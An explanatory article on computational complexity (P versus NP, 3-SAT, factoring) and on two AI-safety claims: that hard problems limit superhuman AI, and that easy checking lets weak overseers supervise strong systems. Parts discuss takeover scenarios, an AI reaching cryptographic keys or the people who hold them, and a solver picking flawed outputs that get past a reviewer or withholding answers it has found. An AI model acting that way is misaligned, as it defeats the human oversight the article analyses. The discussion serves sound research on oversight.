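# Computational hardness and AI safety: whether problems that are hard to solve but easy to check make superhuman systems safe to oversee

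## Finding an answer and checking one

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes and how that work grows as the problem gets larger. Its central open question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. People who argue about artificial intelligence draw on the theory for two claims. One is that some problems are so hard that no machine will solve them, however intelligent it is. The other is that people can safely supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves, because checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Both claims depend on what "hard" and "easy" mean, and those words have narrower meanings in the theory than in ordinary speech.

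### Growth, P and NP

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow. Theorists rate it by the number of steps it needs on an input of length n. If that number stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Comparing every name on a list with every other name takes about n^2 steps, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. An exponential-time algorithm that takes 2^n steps does twice the work each time the input grows by one item. At n = 100, n^3 is one million, while 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30.

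Theorists call an algorithm "fast" or "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time. This usage is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as fast but needs about 10^30 steps on an input of length two. It has lasted because most of the polynomial-time algorithms people find have small exponents, and because a procedure that chains several polynomial-time steps still runs in polynomial time.

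P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a chain of friendships links two users of a social network. The algorithm marks the first user's friends, then their friends, and so on until it reaches the second user or has no one left to mark. It looks at each friendship at most twice.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that mathematicians call a clique. A list of 300 names is a certificate. To check it, a computer looks up 44,850 pairs, which takes a moment. Finding the list is another matter.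 With roughly three billion users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and according to Fortnow nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. (The general problem allows any network and any size of group.)

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need a certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, known as "P versus NP".

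### One problem worked through

The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. An instance consists of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions, each naming at most three variables. The problem is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition at once. Here is a small instance with four variables:

1. A is true, or B is true, or C is true.
2. A is false, or B is true, or D is true.
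3. B is false, or C is true, or D is false.
4. A is false, or B is false, or C is false.
5. A is true, or C is false, or D is true.

Four variables allow 2^4 = 16 assignments. Setting all four to true fails because it violates condition 4. Setting A and B to true and C and D to false works, because A satisfies conditions 1 and 5, B satisfies condition 2, D satisfies condition 3 and C satisfies condition 4. That assignment is a certificate, and checking it only required looking at each of the five conditions once. In this instance, each condition excludes exactly two of the 16 assignments, and no two conditions exclude the same one. That leaves six assignments that work, so a solver would soon find one.

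With 100 variables and 400 conditions, there are 2^100 possible assignments, about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need roughly 40 billion years to try them all, about three times the age of the universe. Checking one assignment still takes at most 1,200 look-ups, three for each condition. Adding ten variables multiplies the number of assignments by 1,024, but a check needs no more look-ups unless the number of conditions also grows.

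The crudest method tries up to 2^100 assignments, but programs called SAT solvers can rule out many at once. They abandon a partial assignment as soon as it breaks a condition, so they never try the assignments that extend it. An instance with 100 variables is small for these programs.

### NP-hard, NP-complete and the worst case

3-SAT is important because every other problem in NP can be reduced to it. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The reduction from 3-SAT to the clique problem creates a point for each variable mentioned in each condition, which gives up to 1,200 points for 400 conditions. It links two points if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other, as "A is true" and "A is false" would. A clique of 400 points then contains one satisfied entry from every condition,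 without contradiction, and so gives an assignment that works. A fast method for cliques would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. 3-SAT and the clique problem are NP-complete, along with tens of thousands of others by Fortnow's count, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns, the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because its answer is a route and not a "yes" or a "no". The version with a distance limit ("is there a round trip of at most 1,000 kilometres?") is NP-complete.

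All of this concerns worst-case hardness, the hardness of the most difficult inputs of each size. If every condition in a 3-SAT instance can be met by making some variable true, then setting all the variables to true solves it, even with a million variables. 3-SAT is NP-complete because of other instances, for which no one knows such a shortcut. So a task can be NP-complete even if its typical inputs, or the ones people care about, are easy.

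### When the answer is "no"

The definition of NP requires certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. The class coNP reverses this and contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. For example, "Is every round trip through these towns longer than 1,000 kilometres?" is in coNP, because a single trip of 990 kilometres proves that the answer is "no". If the answer is "yes", no known kind of short certificate works for every map. A "yes" to an NP question is an existential claim ("there is an x such that ..."), which one example can prove, while a "yes" to a coNP question is a universal claim ("for every x ..."), which one example can only refute.

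Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts a case that shows how much computation it can take to prove that an answer is the best one. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length by adding up the distances, but proving that no shorter trip existed meant ruling out every alternative. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They closed the gap on 20 May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, and proved that the route Helsgaun had found in 2003 was the shortest possible.

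Universal claims are sometimes easy to check. The consultant John D. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that for some optimisation problems, such as linear programming, the solver can supply a certificate that its solution is the best possible, so a phone could check what a large computer found. But most theorists expect that NP-complete problems have no short certificates for their "no" answers, though this is also unproved.

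Some problems, called undecidable, cannot be solved by any algorithm. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly in all cases. If one did, a programmer could use it to build a program D, which takes the text of any program, works out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist. The proof does not depend on limits on time or memory, so faster hardware would not help. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Like NP-hardness, undecidability concerns a whole class of inputs, and it is still easy to tell that many individual programs stop.

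### Factoring

Splitting a whole number into its prime factors is a second example of a problem whose answer is harder to find than to check, and much of internet security has relied on that difference. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to factor a 270-digit challenge number. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors, which any reader can confirm with one multiplication.

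Finding such factors takes much more work. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, had factored a slightly smaller number with 260 digits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth some $414,000. AI agents helped to tune the software, but the algorithm was the general number field sieve, which is decades old. The larger number is 896 bits long, while keys in common use have 2,048 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged those keys still out of reach for ordinary computers.

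Factoring can be posed as a yes-or-no problem: "does this number have a factor, other than 1, below k?" A factor below k certifies a "yes". The complete list of prime factors certifies a "no", since there are also short certificates that each factor is prime. Because both answers have short certificates, factoring is probably not NP-complete. A fast factoring method would break much of today's cryptography without making 3-SAT any easier.

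### What nobody has proved

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, so when theorists call an NP-complete problem hard, they mean that nobody knows a fast way to solve it and most of them believe none exists.

A proof that P and NP differ would have to exclude every possible fast algorithm, including those that look nothing like a search. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow gives a colleague's made-up example of such an algorithm. It computes certain characteristic numbers, the eigenvalues, of the table of who is friends with whom, and reports a clique if two of them in prime-numbered positions are far enough apart. This does not work, but a proof would have to rule it out, along with infinitely many other procedures just as odd. Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine.

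Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far". The two theorists disagree about when a proof will come, but both expect it to show that P ≠ NP.

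Researchers have less reason to think that no fast method exists for factoring. Rumours of one circulated in November 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such an algorithm. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the schemes. Outsiders can say only that no fast factoring method for ordinary computers is public.

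"Exponential time" is also often used loosely, for any running time that grows faster than every polynomial. Some of these running times grow more slowly than a true exponential, including that of the number field sieve. Another example is the 3-SAT algorithm with which an OpenAI model has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026).

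Resolving P versus NP also wouldn't settle what computers can do in practice. Fortnow observes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks still work well on the instances people care about.

### The two claims

The claim that hardness limits every machine can now be set out in steps:

1. An AI system, however intelligent, is a computer running some algorithm.
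2. The tasks that would give such a system great power over people, such as long-range planning, design and code-breaking, contain problems that are undecidable, NP-hard or, like factoring, without a known fast method.
3. No algorithm solves such problems in a feasible time once the inputs are large.
4. So no AI system can carry out all of those tasks, and greater intelligence will not change that.

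For undecidable problems, an argument like Turing's establishes the third premise. For NP-hard problems, the premise assumes that P ≠ NP, and even then it covers only the worst inputs of each size. The second premise has to be about the inputs a system would actually encounter, so whether the overall argument works depends a good deal on how much those inputs overlap with the worst-case ones.

The claim that easy checking makes oversight possible involves a solver, meaning the more capable system that produces answers, and an overseer, the weaker person or program that has to judge them:

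1. For many important tasks, the solver can supply an answer with evidence that takes far less work or skill to check than to find.
2. The check is sound: no false answer passes it, or passes only with a small known probability.
3. The overseer is able to carry out the check.
4. The overseer acts only on answers that pass.
5. So the overseer can safely use a solver much more capable than itself, without having to trust it.

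Cook's post contains a more modest version of this argument, which is that generative AI's unreliability does not matter if verifying is much easier than generating. Cook has in mind a tool that makes mistakes, but the claim about oversight must also hold in the harder case where the solver chooses answers because they will pass the check.

The first claim requires only that finding an answer is hard, while the second requires only that checking one is easy. If somebody published a practical algorithm showing that P = NP, the first claim would lose all its examples from NP, including 3-SAT. The second would not be affected, because checking an assignment for 100 variables would still take at most 1,200 look-ups, and the overseer could now find one without help.

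The Swedish route supports the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2003 nobody could say whether a shorter one existed, and a cleverer machine would have faced the same mass of competing routes. This is the kind of case the first claim depends on. But if a solver had simply told an overseer that the route was the shortest, the overseer would have had no quick way to check. Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful solver, enlarge the range of statements that such an overseer can confirm. Without something of that kind, the problem's hardness limits both the solver and the overseer.

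## The view that hard problems limit every machine

People who argue that computational hardness limits AI are usually responding to the fear that a machine more intelligent than its makers would improve itself and soon become too powerful for people to resist. Some reply that every computer faces intractable problems, however intelligent it is. Others argue that one specific task the machine or its makers would have to carry out is intractable.

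### Hardness as a technical term

Keith Adams makes the broad reply in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay on the website of his investment firm, Pebblebed. Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, observes that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it, so arguments about "superintelligence" rest on intuitions about what being clever makes possible. Hardness, however, has a precise meaning. Results about it hold for any machine that works on the same principles as present computers and for every algorithm it could run, including those that nobody has thought of yet, so a more intelligent solver can't find a fast algorithm for a problem that has none.

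Adams's examples are planning the shortest round trip, finding true/false values that satisfy a formula, and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry (the knapsack problem). Problems like these come up constantly in ordinary work, and Adams concludes that they will limit an AI just as they limit people. He thinks people who discuss superintelligence overlook this, assuming the machine has godlike skill with information and going straight to how it might act on the physical world, for example by seizing the power grid.

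Adams also suggests building barriers on purpose. Breaking a good cipher without the key requires solving a problem that nobody can solve in a feasible time, and people who want to contain AI could look for obstacles of the same kind. He does not claim to have a design for one, and he concedes that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. His main demand is that anyone who wants to nationalise the AI industry or prohibit whole areas of research should have a formal case at least as strict as complexity theory.

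Adams's own case falls short of that standard, because the theorems concern the worst inputs of each size and he gives no reason to think that the routing, scheduling and packing problems an AI would meet are among them. The proposal for barriers needs an even stronger guarantee. A cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key that its users pick at random, whereas NP-completeness implies at most that some inputs are hard. Cryptographers often rely instead on problems such as factoring, and judge their hardness from decades of failed attacks.

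### Designing a better mind

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who teaches at Singularity University, uses computational hardness to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, each in less time than the last. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay first published in early 2014, he argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet exact simulation is still impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, doubling the size of the system quadruples the work.

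Naam then supposes that designing a mind follows the same square law, so that a mind of ability N takes N² units of work. If a team of ability 1 builds the first AI, and that AI has an ability of 2, the team has done 2² = 4 units of work. The AI works twice as fast, so in the same time it does 8 units, enough for a mind of ability √8 (about 2.83), a gain of 41%. That successor does 11.3 units, enough for a mind of ability 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking and ability never passes 4, because a mind of ability 4 does 16 units in the same time, just enough to design another mind of ability 4.

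In the original version of the essay, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam wrote that the AI would design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from letting the AI do 2 units of work instead of 8, since √2 is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. But 2 units is twice the work needed to design a mind of ability 1, and the team had already built one of ability 2. The updated essay gives gains of 40% and then 19%, and at most a doubling overall, which agrees with the calculation above.

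Naam concludes that no takeoff will happen unless the difficulty of designing intelligence grows linearly or very nearly so. This conclusion depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured. The table shows the results of his calculation with other exponents, with abilities given as multiples of the original team's.

| Work needed for a mind of ability N | Ability of the first AI's successor | Ceiling on ability |
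|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | none |
| N^1.1 | 3.76 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 3.17 | 8 |
| N² | 2.83 | 4 |
| N³ | 2.52 | 2.83 |

Even at the N² ceiling, a machine would have four times the ability of the whole team that built the first one. Gwern argues against Naam that improvement does not have to go on forever to matter, because wherever it stops will be above the human level.

The ceiling also depends on giving every generation the same time and hardware. Under the N² law, an AI of ability 2 can design a mind of ability 4 in twice the time the team took to design the first AI. Getting from 4 to 8 takes four times as long as the team took, and getting from 8 to 16 takes eight times as long. Progress slows but doesn't stop, and extra computers would shorten each step. In a follow-up post with a graph by a reader named Paul Baumbart, Naam acknowledges that the curves leave out hardware that becomes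 available over time.

Naam's example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This did not lead to an explosion, and the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, whereas each gain in the N² model is smaller than the one before, so the example is evidence against a sudden leap but provides little support for a ceiling.

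Naam has a stronger point about where the process starts. He expects the first smarter-than-human AI to be much less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it, combined. Suppose the team's work had produced an AI with half the team's ability. Under the N² law, that takes 0.5² = 0.25 units of work. Working alone for the same length of time, the AI would do half as much, 0.125 units, and design a successor with about 0.35 of the team's ability, weaker than itself. The AI need not work alone, though, and Naam imagines the organisations that already do this research offering it good jobs.

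None of this implies that machines will stay below human level. Naam believes that people can build digital minds, and his argument is about how fast those minds would improve. An early reply, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), compares the question to the Drake equation for intelligent extraterrestrial life, whose answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

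### Learning to behave like a person

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her co-authors make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by training a machine on data about people. Their claim rests on a theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can repeatedly sample error-free pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is certain to exist.

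They call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of m bits. For every situation, a subset B_s of the set B of all behaviours counts as human-like. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from the distribution D of situations and behaviours, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

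The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. With ε(n) = 1/n² and n = 100, the program would have to succeed 25.01% of the time. The method's probability of finding such a program, δ(n), can be just as small.

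To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but a proof that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that telling them apart is NP-hard. The reduction then goes as follows:

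1. Suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Feed its strings to the method as "situations" and its labels as "behaviours", with K = k.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples and count its correct predictions.
4. Repeat the learning and testing many times, and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If it does not, answer "chance".

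If a perfect program exists, at least one of the runs will almost certainly produce a program that beats guessing, and if no program can beat guessing, none of the runs will. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and with it every problem in NP. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, possibly ones that make random choices.

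Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way of making the pieces and fitting them together would be a fast way of making the whole. They add that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a feasible procedure that is sure to find it. They do not deny that thinking is a form of computation. They want cognitive scientists to use computational ideas to test theories of the mind, and to stop treating trained systems as models of it.

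### Which data the theorem covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy found that the letter D stands for two different things. In the informal problem, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The second step of the reduction depends on this switch, because the labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance instance need not have anything to do with people. A learning method could work very well on human behaviour but fail on those labels, in which case the reduction would be invalid.

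Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Because someone might insist that the networks only seem to have learned it, Guerzhoy adds a trivial case. The proof would also show that it is intractable to learn to tell images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale of 0 to 255, from brighter ones.

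According to Guerzhoy, the proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which theorists have known since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it, produces unlearnable patterns. Human behaviour has much more structure. People's chess moves follow the rules, and the scenes they look at have the regularities of natural images. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of extending the result to human behaviour with calling a particular satisfiability instance intractable because the general problem is NP-complete. A fast algorithm can solve that instance if each of its conditions involves only two variables.

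He also considers ways to repair the proof. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm by hand, so some part of human behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything else. But people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning becomes easier if the data include these written steps, and without them the task may be one that nobody cares about, such as predicting what a person will write when enciphering a message with a secret random key. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for how real learning methods favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, succeed partly because their design suits natural images.

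Van Rooij had put some weight on the theorem's restriction to distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes too little, since it still allows data full of strings that no person would ever produce. Van Rooij had worded the result more carefully in talks before the paper came out. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reports it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is a large qualification, because practical learning methods do make such assumptions. However, it concerns the models, so it does not address the main flaw that Guerzhoy identifies, which concerns the data.

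Guerzhoy's objection is sound and leaves the central claim of van Rooij and colleagues unproved, though, as he points out, it does not show that learning human behaviour is feasible. The theorem is also about resembling people, which is different from outperforming them. Gwern illustrates the difference with figures from the board game Go. The first version of AlphaGo trained on the moves of human players and could predict about 55% of them. AlphaGo Zero, which plays far better, predicts only about 51%.

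### Gwern's eight steps

In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argues that computers did not make mathematicians obsolete. NASA now has far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human "computers" doing calculations in the 1960s. He concludes that because theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for machines, people who can extend the boundary of what computers solve "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

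Gwern observes that Myhrvold's examples of AI's successes, chess and Go, weigh against his argument. Deciding who will win from a given position on a Go board of any size may be harder than any problem in NP, yet machines now play Go far better than people do. In 2026 AI systems also proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which is the kind of work Myhrvold expected to stay with people. He sounded less skeptical by March 2025, when GeekWire reported his view that AI would eventually match human intelligence, though only after at least one more "miracle".

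Naam and Myhrvold both leave steps unstated. Gwern fills them in to get a complete argument:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve tasks in those classes only when the inputs are small.
3. So the best agent can handle inputs only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
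5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So if an AI became the best agent, it would make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of AI will have only small long-term effects.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five either doubtful or false.

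The first step treats every task in a hard class as a worst case, but individual tasks can be much easier. Quicksort can take about n² steps to sort n items on unlucky inputs, yet programmers often use it because on ordinary inputs it usually beats methods with better guarantees. The same is true of much harder problems. By Gwern's account, researchers have found exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem for as many as 85,900 cities. A planning program turned one of its tasks into a satisfiability problem with 19.9 million variables and 70 million conditions, and solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

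Agents can also accept an approximate answer or a small chance of error. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities whose length was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, and few travellers would need a shorter one. Each run of one well-known randomised test for prime numbers has at most a one in four chance of wrongly classifying a composite number as prime, so ten independent runs reduce that chance to less than one in a million. Sometimes changing the problem is easiest. A warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person can still do its job if its owners paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

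Approximation also has limits, which Gwern does not dwell on. If each condition in a 3-SAT instance names exactly three variables, choosing values at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies all the conditions. So on the worst inputs, finding a good answer can be as hard as finding a perfect one. Solvers do well in practice because such inputs rarely arise.

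Gwern objects to the third step on the grounds that complexity theory deliberately ignores the speed of the machine and the quality of the code. Better programs and special-purpose chips can make a computation several orders of magnitude faster, and a powerful agent can acquire more computers. How much this helps depends on how running time grows with the size of the input, n. If it grows as n², a million times more computing power makes the largest feasible input a thousand times bigger, but if it grows as 2^n, the same increase adds only about 20 to n. Gwern's objection is therefore strong for problems with modest growth but weak for exponential ones, unless approximation or some regularity in the inputs first reduces the running time.

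The fourth and fifth steps assume that small advantages stay small, but in competition they often don't. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with profit margins of a few per cent would gain a great deal by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. Advantages also accumulate over repeated contests. Komodo, probably the strongest chess program in 2016, was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game against Carlsen. If every game has a winner, Komodo would be 99.8% likely to win a five-game match.

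Gwern's comparison with animals applies to the same steps. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. The later neurons presumably added less than the earlier ones, yet people still remade the planet. The comparison is loose, since an elephant has 267 billion neurons and people owe much of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation. But AI systems can share knowledge too, and they can multiply far more easily than people, which undermines the seventh step. Training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more, while running a second copy of a champion program requires only another computer.

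### What hardness leaves open

In a remark quoted by Gwern, Scott Aaronson says that if P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to electronic computers. It therefore cannot show that one will stay ahead of the other. To defeat humanity, Aaronson points out, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. In chess, for example, Komodo would win nearly every match against Carlsen, although neither can search the game to its end.

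P ≠ NP rules out a fast procedure that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that this does not limit what an AI can do in practice, because the AI can exploit a regularity in the particular instance it faces or find a way to avoid solving the problem.

In the comments on the post, one reader suggests that combinatorial explosion might be a soft limit on intelligence, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every added step and even a clever planner eventually has to try things out. Someone replies that people designed engines and processors with vastly less trial and error than evolution would have needed. This is good evidence that intelligence can avoid most blind search, but it doesn't show that every goal can be reached on the first attempt. Hardness is therefore some evidence against scenarios in which a machine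 works out a long plan in advance and has to get every step right, though much weaker evidence if the machine can experiment and correct its mistakes, as human engineers do.

Adams's barriers also still limit machines to some extent. If the hardness assumption behind a cipher holds, which is less certain after the failures of 2026, then a machine without the key can't read the message, even if it outperforms people at everything else. But attackers seldom have to solve the hard problem. According to Gwern, the US National Security Agency has got round encryption by intercepting computers in the post to tamper with their hardware, tapping unencrypted links between data centres, stealing private keys and planting back doors in software. An AI with access to the computers that store the keys, or to the people who look after them, would have similar options. A hard problem can stop such a system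 only if the system has no way to reach its goal without solving it, and complexity theory has no theorem about whether other ways exist.

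## The view that a weaker overseer can check a stronger solver

If hard problems do not stop machines from outdoing people, people need a way to use such machines without trusting them. If answers are easy to check, an overseer can do this by accepting only those that pass a sound check. The overseer also rewards only those answers during training, so the solver learns to produce answers that pass. Jan Leike, who led research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has made the fullest case for this approach.

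### Why cleverness doesn't help against a sound check

Suppose an overseer wants two whole numbers, other than 1 and 8,051, whose product is 8,051, and the solver offers 83 and 97. The overseer multiplies them, gets 8,051 and accepts. It would have rejected 79 and 103, whose product is 8,137. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the solver is honest or how it found the numbers. Even a brilliant solver can't get a wrong pair accepted, because any pair that meets these conditions is a correct answer.

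Every problem in NP has an efficient checking algorithm. If the right answer is "no", the algorithm rejects every possible certificate, so even a superhuman solver cannot find one that it would accept.

Some sound checks use randomness. To check that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, an overseer can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n³. A wrong C passes each round with probability at most one half, so it passes twenty independent rounds with probability less than one in a million. This bound holds for every wrong C, so the solver can't improve its chances by choosing C strategically, as long as it has to hand over C before the overseer picks r.

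A human reviewer who misses one flawed report in a thousand offers a much weaker guarantee. That rate is an average over the reports people happen to submit. A more capable solver has an advantage against such a reviewer, because a solver that could draft a million flawed reports and predict the reviewer's reaction to each could choose from the thousand or so that would get through.

Even a sound check can't force the solver to reveal a solution it has found. A solver that has factored a number can still report that it hasn't.

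### From formal problems to ordinary work

Hardly anyone disputes the argument as applied to NP problems. Leike and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, also believe that checking is easier than doing in most human work. The AI researcher Jason Wei thinks this is true of many tasks, with important exceptions. There is more disagreement about alignment research. Leike thinks it is easier to check than to do, at least if reviewers have help from AI, but Christiano is less sure.

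*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives everyday examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell which football team is winning, though few of them could play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. An employer spends far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if those judgements contained no information, promotions and dismissals would be random.

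Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence that reviewing is reliable than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random, roughly the conference's actual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree on a paper that is wrong, and Leike leaves open whether the accepted papers advance knowledge.

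Leike also gives counterexamples. Few buyers of nutritional supplements can test them, and the market is full of products that lack the promised ingredients. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Leike used the signature example again in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk at a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. How easy something is to check can therefore depend on how people design it.

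Christiano argues from experience in research and development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had argued that people could not verify the kind of AI proposals that would make the world safe. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in practice checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this claim. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano about delegation to it.

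Even on Christiano's view, the overseer's test has to improve along with the solver for most work, although checking factors by multiplying them is an exception. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people probably wouldn't be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI pursue any reward as hard as it can, and he is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter along with the system in training.

### What AI learns first

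Cheap tests also affect which abilities AI systems acquire. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers and training shifts it towards those that score well, so its developers need a way of scoring them. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

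- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes only seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers by how good they are, as well as sorting right from wrong.

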